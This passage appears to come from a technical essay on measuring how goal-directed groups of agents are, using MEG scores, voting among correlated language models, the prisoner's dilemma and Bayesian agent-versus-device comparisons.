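| What the measurer models | Score (nats) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| The pair, pooled model | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| The pair, separate-information model | 1.386 | 1.386 |
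| One agent, with a partner who follows the coin | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| One agent, with a partner who turns at random | 0 | 0.693 |

In the pooled model, a single agent sees the coin and turns both keys. Two of its four options, left-left and right-right, open the lock, and the supposed goal gives no reason to prefer either. The most random policy that always succeeds picks each half the time, whatever the coin shows. A forecaster who uses this policy assigns probability 1/2 to what the agents do and scores −0.693, which is 0.693 nats better than chance. The goal of opening the lock explains why the turns match, but not why both agents turn left on heads.

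If the target also includes the coin, a utility function can reward opening the lock in the direction that the coin indicates. Each side of the coin then has only one best option, and the pooled score rises to 1.386.

In the separate-information model, each agent's turn may depend on the coin, but any further randomness is the agent's own. Two agents who randomise separately will sometimes fail to match, so to succeed every time, both must have the same fixed turn for each side of the coin. Four joint policies meet this condition: both follow the coin, both do the reverse, both always turn left, or both always turn right. None contains any randomness, so they tie for the most random policy with perfect success. MEG's definition keeps all tied policies as models and uses the one that best predicts the observed behaviour. Here that is "both follow the coin", which predicts perfectly, so the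 score is 0 − (−1.386) = 1.386.

This score is a little too high because the measurer picks the right convention after seeing the behaviour, while a forecaster who knew only the goal couldn't tell which of the four the pair had adopted. A forecaster who initially gave the four equal weight would predict the first trial no better than the pooled model does. But they would soon learn the convention, and not knowing it at the start would reduce their total improvement over chance by only ln 4, or 1.386 nats. After 20 trials in which the coin has landed both ways, their total improvement is 26.3 nats, compared with 27.7 for someone who knew the convention all along and 13.9 for the pooled model. The overstatement therefore hardly matters with a long record, but it could account for much of the score if the record is short or there are thousands of possible conventions.

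A single agent's score depends on what the measurer assumes about its partner. If the partner keeps following the coin, the agent opens the lock only by following it too, so its actual policy is the unique best one and it scores the full 0.693. If the measurer instead replaces the partner with one that turns at random, the lock opens half the time whatever the agent does. All its policies then have the same expected utility, so the score is 0, as it was for the mouse and the sunshine. The agent behaves the same way in both cases. When its partner is unpredictable, its turns can't be evidence of whether it is indifferent to the lock.

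If the measurer doesn't know about the coin, the pooled model gives the higher score instead. The record then shows left-left half the time and right-right the other half. The pooled score is still 0.693, but the separate-information score drops from 1.386 to 0, because two agents with no shared observation would have to randomise separately, and no such pair predicts this record better than chance. Agents that coordinate through a channel missing from the measurer's diagram, such as a shared random seed or an unrecorded message board, could therefore look aimless in the separate-information model.

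The pooled model has the opposite weakness, because it treats information held by one member as available to the whole group. For example, the lock could be changed to open only if both keys turn in the direction the coin indicates, with the coin hidden from the second agent. If the first agent follows the coin and the second turns its key at random, they open the lock half the time, which is the most any policy could achieve with this information. The separate-information score is 0.69 nats, all of it from the first agent. The second agent would add nothing even if it always turned left, because an agent that can't see the coin has no reason to prefer either direction. The pooled score is only 0.14 nats, because a single agent that saw the coin and turned both keys would succeed every time, and by that standard the pair appears only weakly goal-directed.

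Computing both the pooled score and the separate-information score is useful when it isn't clear how information flows within a group. A much higher separate-information score suggests that the members have a settled convention or do well despite poor communication. A much higher pooled score suggests that they share something the diagram leaves out.

### What separate information costs

Scoring the pooled model works much like scoring a single agent. If the members' combined observations reveal the state of the world, the group faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and soft value iteration still works. For each level of success, there is one most random policy, and the search for β can't get stuck at a wrong value. The main difficulty is the number of joint actions, since ten members with four actions each have more than a million combinations to choose from at every step.

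With separate information, these guarantees fail. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents turn left after a particular side of the coin. The lock then opens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which contains the product of p and q and so isn't linear in the joint policy. If both agents always turn left, the lock always opens, and the same is true if both always turn right. But if we average these two policies agent by agent, each agent turns left half the time, and the lock opens only half the time. The pooled model doesn't have this problem, because it can average the *joint* actions and choose left-left half the time and right-right otherwise.

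Working with the frequencies of states and actions solved this problem for a single agent with many decisions, but it doesn't help here. Although expected utility is still linear in those frequencies, some mixtures of frequencies that the group can reach are themselves unreachable. For example, the group can play left-left or right-right, but agents that randomize independently can't produce an even mixture of the two.

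Tewolde and colleagues state the general result that, without perfect recall, expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the individual actions. Its degree can be as high as the number of decisions along a single path through the game. They can also turn any polynomial into the expected utility of some forgetful player. Finding a group's best policy can therefore be as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial, which may have many separate peaks.

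The most random policy is also no longer unique, even for imperfect groups. For a pair that opens the original lock 80% of the time, the pooled model has a single most random policy, which gives 40% probability to each matching combination and 10% to each of the others. The separate-information model has four. In each of them, both agents favour the same direction, and each agent chooses it with a probability of about 0.89. The four policies differ in which direction the agents favour for heads and for tails.

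MEG is still well defined, because the definition takes the best of all the tied models, but MacDermott and colleagues' simple algorithm isn't guaranteed to find that model. The natural adaptation is to update each agent's rule in turn while holding its partner's fixed. Suppose β starts at 0, with both modelled agents turning their keys at random. The real pair opens the lock more often than the model does, so β rises. But as long as each agent's partner turns at random, left and right are equally good, and a higher β changes nothing. The modelled agents would keep turning at random, and the procedure would give a score of 0 for a pair whose true score is 1.386. If they instead began with a slight preference for left, they would settle on always turning left, which is a terrible prediction whenever the coin lands tails. Running the search from many starting points and keeping the best result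 would give a lower bound on the score, as the search over unknown utility functions does.

In larger problems, even finding one good policy can be out of reach. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study teams whose members share a reward but have only their own observations. They prove that planning for a team of two or more is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. By contrast, planning for an ordinary Markov decision process takes only polynomial time.

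Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given a few types of tile, rules about which types may be neighbours, and the size of a square grid, the puzzle is to decide whether the tiles can fill the grid legally. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. The environment picks two positions in the grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's position, and the team pays a penalty if the two tiles break a rule. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole grid, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. A single agent that saw both positions would only have to name two compatible tiles. The difficulty therefore comes from dividing the information, and it disappears in the pooled model.

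The result applies to planning, whereas a goal-directedness score evaluates past behaviour. But MEG's model policies cover every level of success, up to the best the group could achieve, so producing the whole range for a separate-information model is at least as hard as planning for the team.

This is a worst case, and many groups will be easier. Writing out every possible course of events, when that is feasible, helps somewhat, but Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is still NP-hard when the game is only three moves deep. Planning is fast if the player forgets only its own past actions and never what it has observed, a case discussed in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025). This corresponds to a team whose members share all their observations but can't see what the others do. The two agents with the coin are such a team, so finding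 a perfect policy for them is easy even though the most random policy isn't unique.

Carminati and colleagues give a method for finding how a team can play well against an opposing team. The computation it needs depends on how much the members' information differs, and the method ran much faster than earlier ones on games where the difference was small. It lets the members toss shared coins beforehand, so the team can also reach mixtures of the outcomes it could reach without them. Using the method to compute a goal-directedness score would require a new definition of the most random policy, because MEG measures randomness separately at each decision. The method still looks promising for agents that write most of what they know to a common log.

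### Do two mice make the measure impossible?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the trouble starts as soon as there is a second agent. They place two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and the two decide simultaneously. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle. In a graph without cycles, one can calculate the probability of any course of events by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A cycle rules this out, and they conclude that the problem becomes computationally intractable. They go on to suggest that accounting for mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable in general. (They have a broader argument as well, that no measure of it could be objective.)

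The cycle comes from how the mice are described. If the two decisions are simultaneous, neither mouse can see the other's decision before making its own, so the graph has no arrows between the two decisions. If the mice react to each other, the first mouse's move at one moment affects the second mouse's move at the next, and the graph needs a separate variable for each move. All the arrows then point forward in time, so there is no cycle. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) likewise defines multi-agent influence diagrams, the standard framework, on graphs without cycles, however closely the agents interact.

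Working out when each decision was made requires a sufficiently detailed log. If two AI agents exchange fifty messages an hour and the log contains only hourly summaries, each summary will seem to depend on the other. The measurer then needs more detailed logs, or can treat the two agents' combined behaviour in each hour as one decision.

After the decisions have dates, a second kind of circularity remains between the mice's *decision rules*, the policies they follow, rather than their individual moves. The best rule for one mouse depends on the other's rule. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this is true even if the second mouse moves after watching the first. When the first mouse heads away from the cheese, the second has to know whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Fox and colleagues draw this dependence in a separate layer of the graph that allows cycles, and keep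 the layer for actual events free of them. The two agents with the lock have the same circularity, because turning left is a good rule only if the partner turns left too.

Circular rules make it hard to work out what the mice *should* do if each pursues its own goal. One would have to find an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which neither mouse could do better by changing its own. A group score needs no equilibrium, because the joint policy is observed and the hypothesis involves only one utility function. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions choosing all the agents' rules collectively as a remedy for circular rules, and modelling the group as one decision-maker does this.

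A one-step version of the example shows how simple the calculation is. Both mice smell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and each independently moves toward it 80% of the time. The supposed group goal is that at least one mouse reaches the cheese, which happens 96% of the time. Three of the four combinations of moves achieve this goal, and the pooled model with the same success rate gives each of them a probability of 0.32 and the fourth 0.04. The model's average log-probability is −1.22, compared with −1.39 for chance, so the pair scores 0.16 nats. The calculation is the same whether the mice are partners or rivals, because the score measures how well the group goal predicts their moves. It doesn't measure what either mouse wants for itself.

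The same is true when the measurer scores one mouse. The measurer treats the other mouse's observed policy as part of the environment, as with the partner who followed the coin, and doesn't have to work out whether that policy is a sensible response to anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example therefore doesn't show that a group score is impossible to define or compute. Their worry about computation is right for large groups whose members have separate information, where Bernstein and colleagues' result applies, but the difficulty comes from the divided information, not from a cycle in the causal graph. The worry also applies to a different hypothesis, that the mice are two agents with separate goals who anticipate each other. Predicting behaviour from that hypothesis usually requires finding an equilibrium, and there may be several.

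## Comparing the group's score with its members' scores

A group can score higher than any of its members, often only because it makes more decisions than one agent does and the score adds up over decisions. A group can also score higher by combining its members' judgements into a better decision than any of them would make alone. Other groups score lower than their best member. MacDermott and colleagues didn't score any groups, so the scores below for the mice, voters and prisoners are new calculations from their formula. These calculations use the pooled model except where noted.

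### Ten mice in ten mazes

Suppose ten mice are in ten separate mazes, each with cheese on the left or the right, and each mouse moves toward its cheese with probability 0.8. Each mouse then scores 0.193 nats for goal-directedness toward its own cheese.

Now suppose the group's goal is the total amount of cheese. The pooled model treats the ten moves as one choice among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Because the total is a sum, the model's probability for a combination is a product of ten separate probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum of ten terms. The best β is ln 2, as it was for one mouse, and the group scores 10 × 0.193 = 1.93 nats.

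Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from accumulation, and the group's higher score comes from accumulation. The score is correct as a measure of evidence, since ten mice provide ten times as much evidence against random movement as one mouse. But the group is no better at getting cheese than its members are.

The *normalised score* removes this effect by dividing a score by the highest value it could take for that set of decisions. One mouse's normalised score is 0.193/0.693 and the group's is 1.93/6.93, both 0.278.

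If the mice act independently, no goal defined by which mice get cheese can give the group a higher score than the sum of its members' scores. This is because no forecaster can expect a better average grade than one who knows the true probabilities, and for independent mice that forecaster's improvement over chance is exactly the sum of the ten individual scores. Some goals give the group a much lower score. For example, if the supposed goal is that all ten mice get their cheese, which happens 11% of the time, the group scores only 0.40.

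The normalised score of such a group therefore never exceeds that of its best member. If a group's normalised score is higher than every member's, either the members' actions combine to produce a shared result or their behaviour is correlated.

### What each correction hides

Dividing by the maximum hides how much evidence there is, since one mouse and ten mice have the same normalised score, 0.278. Adding members that act at random also lowers the normalised score. One perfect mouse scores 1, but if nine mice that move at random join it, the group scores 0.1. Members with more options also count for more. An agent that picks one file out of 1,024 contributes as much to the maximum as all ten mice.

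Another correction is to divide the score by the number of decisions, which gives 0.193 for both the mouse and the group. This works if every decision has the same number of options, but the result depends on how the measurer divides up the behaviour. A mouse that always finds the one right exit out of four scores 1.386 for one decision. If the measurer records the same route as two left-or-right turns, the mouse scores 0.693 per decision, although its normalised score is 1 in both cases.

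The measurer can also subtract the sum of the members' scores from the group's score. The excess is 0 for the ten mice, which is correct because they don't interact. Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge (2014), in *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions*, similarly define synergy as the amount by which a team's performance differs from what we would expect. But the excess doesn't measure how goal-directed the group or its members are, because ten perfect mice and ten random mice both get 0.

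The excess also depends on how the measurer scores the members. For the two agents that turned their keys according to a coin, the excess can be −0.693, 0, 0.693 or 1.386, depending on whether the measurer pools their information and whether each agent's partner follows the coin or turns at random. Anyone who reports an excess therefore has to state both choices.

### Three voters and one move

Suppose three agents steer one cart through a maze. Each votes for left or right and is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the cart goes where the majority votes. All three are correct with probability 0.512, and exactly two are correct with probability 0.384, so the cart reaches the cheese with probability 0.896.

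The cart's move is one binary decision, and at this success rate it scores 0.359 nats. Each voter scores 0.193, whether it steers alone or votes with the others. Its vote matters less when there are other voters, but MEG doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. With eleven voters, the cart's success rate is 0.988 and its score is 0.630, close to the maximum of 0.693.

The normalised score rises from 0.278 to 0.518 with three voters and to 0.908 with eleven. The group still makes only one choice where a single voter would make one, so this gain doesn't come from counting more decisions. Every voter was already aiming for the cheese, so the group has no new goal, unlike the actor-critic pair, whose goal neither part has.

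The measurer can easily miss this gain by treating the three votes as three group decisions. The score is still 0.359, because four of the eight combinations of votes bring the cart to the cheese and all four serve the supposed goal equally well. But the highest possible score is now 2.08, so the normalised score falls to 0.173, below that of a single voter.

The gain also depends on what the measurer thinks the voters know. The calculation above assumes that each voter sees where the cheese is and sometimes votes wrongly. Suppose instead that each voter has an unreliable sense of smell and always votes for the side where it smells cheese. If the measurer records what each voter smelled, every voter makes the best use of what it knows and scores the full 0.693. The majority scores the same, so the gain disappears. Voting makes the cart more accurate in both cases, but it raises the score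 only if the measurer attributes the errors to the voters' behaviour rather than to their information.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

Voting helps because when one voter errs, the others usually outvote it. If all the voters err on the same occasions, the majority is right exactly when each of them is, so adding voters leaves the score at 0.193.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model the cases in between. Each voter's judgement has one component that all the voters share and another of its own. The *latent correlation*, ρ, is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared component. Adding voters averages out their individual components but leaves the shared one. If each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

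Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A theorem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the same kind of limit.

Li and Hai then estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. For openly available models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. If voters with this correlation are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a majority vote an accuracy of 86% and a score of 0.29 as the number of voters grows without limit. This score is lower than that of three independent voters.

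Copies of one model did even worse. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote among three samples reduced the average loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001. On tasks like these, two hundred copies of one agent may be little better than a single copy.

Using better models won't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models that share a developer or a base architecture.

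Voting among copies can even reduce accuracy. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as more samples from one model vote, the accuracy of the vote approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time on three quarters of them and 35% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it scores 0.193. A large committee of copies will nearly always be right on the first kind of question and wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to 75% and the score to 0.131.

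This committee is more consistent than a single copy, but it is right less often. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and correctness separately by dividing a model's errors into *bias*, a steady tendency toward particular wrong answers, and *variance*, the differences among its answers to the same question on repeated attempts. They drew 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

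Hägele and colleagues also found that variance makes up more of a model's error when the model reasons for longer or takes more actions. Averaging would therefore be most useful on long tasks. But they point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because one usually can't reset the world and try again.

In a search over utility functions, consistent errors can look like a goal. Suppose the target in the yes-or-no example includes the kind of question as well as whether the answer is right. A utility function can then reward right answers to the first kind of question and wrong answers to the second. Under the best such function, a single copy scores 0.38, and a large committee's score approaches the maximum of 0.693. The committee therefore appears highly goal-directed, even though the copies have only repeated the model's usual mistakes.

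Shared errors can have this effect even without a vote. Suppose two mice in separate mazes run the same program, and on every trial they either both find their cheese (80% of the time) or both miss it. Measured against total cheese, the pair scores 0.385, the sum of their individual scores. But if the measurer can use any utility function over the pair's results, a function that strongly penalises unequal results brings the score close to 0.886. The additional 0.50 nats comes entirely from the correlation and doesn't show that either mouse cares what happens to the other. The separate-information model avoids this mistake and gives 0.385, because the mice can't share randomness in it.

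### When the best member outscores the group

A group can also score lower than its best member. Suppose one mouse finds its cheese 90% of the time and another moves at random, finding its cheese 50% of the time. The better mouse scores 0.368 alone. If the supposed goal is total cheese, with both mice's cheese counting equally, the pair scores only 0.165.

The model policy has a single rationality parameter for the whole group. The mice succeed 70% of the time on average, so the best model predicts 70% for each, which is too low for one mouse and too high for the other. If the utility function can weight the two mice's cheese differently, the best choice gives the random mouse's cheese no weight, and the score returns to 0.368. The normalised score is only 0.266, half of the better mouse's 0.531, because the random mouse's move counts toward the maximum.

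In this example, the better mouse gets just as much cheese as it did alone, so the loss comes from how the measurer describes the pair. But a group can actually perform worse when weaker members influence a shared decision. If three voters who are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 steer the cart by majority, the cart reaches the cheese 79% of the time and the group scores 0.182. The group would do better to follow only the best voter.

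Language models can lose accuracy in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The teams scored slightly lower than their best member on four sets of test questions. On a fifth, the mathematics set MATH-500, they scored 63% while their best member scored 73.5%. Each set had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

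When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member had the most expertise on each problem, the teams beat the best individual on four of the five sets. In practice, a team wouldn't usually have this information. The paper's headline losses of 6.3% to 41.1% come from a stricter comparison, with an imaginary team that is right whenever at least one member is.

The losses were clearer in two tasks where teams ranked items by their usefulness for survival and one member had the official answers. Even when the team knew who the expert was, its ranking error was more than 50% higher than the expert's. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert. In the transcripts for the moon-landing task, teams did worse when the other members proposed compromises and better when they deferred to the expert. Compromising also seems to have some benefit, since a member whom the researchers told to sabotage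 the ranking did little damage.

### Two defectors who minimise the total

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

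Suppose both players always defect, and we measure how strongly the pair pursues the highest total payoff. The pair's MEG score is 1.386, the maximum for two binary choices, even though mutual defection produces a total of 2, the lowest of the four possible outcomes. The score is high because minimising the total gets the same MEG score as maximising it. The signed score is −1.386, because the pair's total is below the average of 4.5 that random play would produce.

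| What both players do | Signed score of each, for its own payoff | Signed score of the pair, for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| Always cooperate | −0.693 | 1.386 |

Each player's score is calculated with the other player's behavior held fixed. The defectors are perfectly directed at their own payoffs and perfectly opposed to the highest total, and the reverse is true of the cooperators. Only the signs of their scores distinguish the two pairs. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the total is 5, slightly above the average for random play, and the pair scores 0.06.

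If the measurer allows any utility function over the four joint outcomes, all of these pairs get the maximum score of 1.386. The outcome in this game is just the players' joint action, so searching over all utility functions has the same defect as measuring how goal-directed a system is toward its own actions.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses other measures that separate individual and collective success. In its games, AI agents act on behalf of people. An agent's individual capability depends on how close its utility comes to the most it could get, given what the others do. The agents' collective capability depends on how much they improve on the total utility that self-interested play could leave them with. By these measures, the two defectors have perfect individual capability and a collective capability of 0.

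Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger than in this example. In some games with two players and two actions, both agents share their users' preferences exactly and respond perfectly to each other, yet the total falls short of the best achievable total by almost the full range of conceivable totals.

### Does any theorem rank groups and members?

There appears to be no published theorem that ranks a group's MEG score against its members' scores. The examples above rule out any simple ranking, because the ten mice together score more than each of them alone, while the pair of unequal mice scores less than its better member.

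Philosophers have discussed a similar question without scores. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) describes the "independence thesis", which holds that rational agents might form irrational groups and irrational agents might form rational ones. The closest formal result is from Sourbut and colleagues, who define four measures covering alignment and capability at the individual and collective levels. They prove that for any values of three of these measures, there is a game in which the fourth takes any chosen value from 0 to 1. The members' individual capability therefore doesn't determine their collective capability. This independence is partly by design, since they wanted measures that could vary separately. They also show that small individual errors can compound, so in some games agents who each fall slightly short of their best response end up close to the worst possible total.

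Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if none of its members would change their own policies when circumstances change. This result can only rule agency out, so it can't be used to rank a group's score against its members' scores. They leave to future work a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

Two other sets of results use logarithmic grades, as MEG does, but apply them to different questions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each agent as a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the agent likes more. It combines the agents by taking a weighted geometric mean of these probabilities and rescaling it. Agents who disagree can sometimes all benefit from combining, but only if there are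 at least three possible outcomes. For example, suppose that two agents both give about 70% to the same favourite, but each gives about 30% to an outcome that the other gives only 0.1%. The combined distribution gives the shared favourite about 95%, and both agents prefer it to their own. These results show when a group can suit all its members, but not whether it is more goal-directed than they are.

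Research on combining forecasts does provide a general ranking of a group against its *average* member. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) shows that a group's performance is approximately its members' average performance plus an adjustment for their diversity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives a decomposition of this kind for logarithmic grades, with the members' forecasts again combined by a geometric mean.

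Suppose one forecaster gives the correct side of the maze a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their grades are −0.105 and −0.693, which average −0.399. The combined forecast is 0.75, with a grade of −0.288. This is better than the average grade, as the theory guarantees, but worse than the better forecaster's grade. Showing that a group scores above its members' average is therefore not enough, because the group may still score below its best member.

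### What to report

The table compares each group with its best member. For the defectors, the members' scores are for their own payoffs, and all the scores are signed.

| Group | Best member | Group score | Best member, normalised | Group, normalised | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mice at 0.8, total cheese | 0.193 | 1.927 | 0.278 | 0.278 | More decisions |
| Majority of three independent voters at 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.359 | 0.278 | 0.518 | A more accurate decision |
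| Majority of eleven independent voters at 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.630 | 0.278 | 0.908 | A more accurate decision |
| Majority of voters at 0.8 with identical errors | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.278 | 0.278 | No difference |
| Mice at 0.9 and 0.5, equal weights | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.531 | 0.119 | One skill level for both mice |
| Mice at 0.9 and 0.5, free weights | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.531 | 0.266 | The random mouse raises the maximum |
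| Majority of voters at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.182 | 0.531 | 0.262 | Weaker voters outvote the best |
| Two defectors, total payoff | 0.693 | −1.386 | 1 | −1 | Each player's interest conflicts with the total |

To show that a group is more goal-directed than its members, a measurer should choose the target and the utility function before looking at the behaviour, then score the group and every member for that same goal. The group passes if its normalised, signed score is higher than every member's. The measurer should also report the raw scores, what counts as a decision, what information each decision uses, and how they handled a member's partners when scoring that member. If they found the utility function by search, they should repeat the comparison with the separate-information model, in case the members only share their mistakes.

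## Comparing one agent, several agents and no agent by Bayes' rule

MEG compares a supposed goal only with random choice, so it doesn't test two other explanations of a group's behaviour. The group may follow a fixed rule, as the left-turning mouse does, or each member may pursue a separate goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a single system is an agent rather than a device, which follows a fixed rule. With some additions, the same calculation can estimate how plausible it is that a group is one agent, several agents or no agent.

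Orseau and colleagues describe a device by its rule, and an agent by a utility function and a tendency to mostly choose the best actions for it. Any system can be described either way, so they compare how simply each description predicts its behaviour. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is the opposite case. It reacts to each position without looking ahead, but describing it as a rule would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

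### Averaging over rules and over goals

An observer usually doesn't know which rule a device would follow or which goal an agent would have. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many rules and many goals, giving each a *prior*, a weight for how plausible it was before anyone saw the behaviour. The average over devices gives one probability for the actions that the system took, and the average over agents gives another. Statisticians call such a probability a *likelihood*, written L here. If agents and devices were equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives

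P(agent | actions) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

In the experiments, the system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 contexts. With four moves to choose from in each, there are over 10¹⁴ possible rules, even before allowing for errors. The average over all of them still has a short formula:

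L(device) = product over contexts of [ (A − 1)! × n₁! × … × n_A! / (n + A − 1)! ]

Here A is the number of possible moves, n is how many times the system was in that context, and nᵢ is how many times it then made move i.

The first time the system enters a context, the formula gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. After n visits, a move that the system has made k times in that context has a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). If the system always makes the same move there, the probability of that move rises from 1/4 to 2/5 to 3/6 and approaches 1. The device description does well when a system meets few contexts and behaves consistently in each.

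To describe an agent, the observer first works out which moves are best for reaching a given balloon from each position. The agent picks one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1, which gives

L(goal) = (product over steps of 1/m) × 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, G) ]

T is the number of steps, G is the number of steps at which the system made a best move, and C(T, G) is the number of ways to choose G steps out of T. At each step, m is the number of best moves available if the system made one of them, and the number of other moves if it didn't. L(agent) is the average of this quantity over the four balloons.

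Unlike MEG, this method doesn't account for how bad a mistake is. On the windy cliff, MEG gave a low score to a policy that acted optimally nine times in ten, but Orseau and colleagues' formula would rate it as strongly goal-directed because most of its moves were optimal. Their method also averages over goals and error rates instead of picking the best-fitting ones as MEG does, so a system that moves at random can't score better than chance on average, however short the record of its moves.

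### Circling, chasing balloons and wandering

The table gives the *negative log-likelihood* of each description in nats. This is the total log-probability with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
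| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of d nats corresponds to odds of e^d to one. The odds are roughly 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 940 to one that the triangle that goes straight to a balloon is an agent. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

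The wall-following result depends on which goals were available. The agents could want only balloons, so the test compared a rule with four goals that had nothing to do with walls, even though Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that this triangle wants to avoid walls. A low probability of "agent" always means that the system is unlikely to be an agent with any of the listed goals.

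The random walk shows a different weakness, which is that Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses it is given, even if all of them are poor. The device description gets a probability of 0.92, but a forecaster who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have a negative log-likelihood of 138.6, better than either description. It is therefore worth including random choice as one of the hypotheses.

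In the fifth experiment, the agent description won only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals. Their *switching prior* gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of dropping its current goal at step t. A change of goal at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the negative log-likelihood, so the agent description can still win if the goal changes rarely, but not if it changes constantly. An agent that had to keep a single goal had a negative log-likelihood of 92.1, far worse than the device's 64.5. The agent description of a group probably needs to allow goal changes too, since a team that finishes one job and starts another would otherwise look aimless.

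### How the priors can decide the answer

With four balloons, equal weight for each goal is a natural choice. When the possible rules and goals are unlimited, the observer needs another way to weight them. Ray Solomonoff's classic proposal gives every computer program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If a program of length ℓ describes the system correctly, the weighted average over all programs predicts almost as well as that program, with a total log-probability at most 0.693ℓ nats lower.

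Using this prior for devices can undermine the method's distinction between agents and devices. Some programs contain a planner, and a planner together with a goal behaves exactly like an agent. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by including the planner's code, which adds a fixed number of bits to the description. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the evidence for "agent" can never exceed about 693 nats, however long the record is.

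Orseau and colleagues consider replacing this prior with the *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. A device description is then penalised for any planning the device does internally, while the agent description is not penalised for planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. This correction is ad hoc, since they give no reason for squaring the weight rather than, say, cubing it. They also suggest that a prior could reflect the observer's own knowledge and computing power, which fits their view that the probability of agency is subjective.

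*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises the more basic objections that the method has trouble in simple settings where only a few behaviours are possible, and that it considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock that happens to block a flow of water for an agent.

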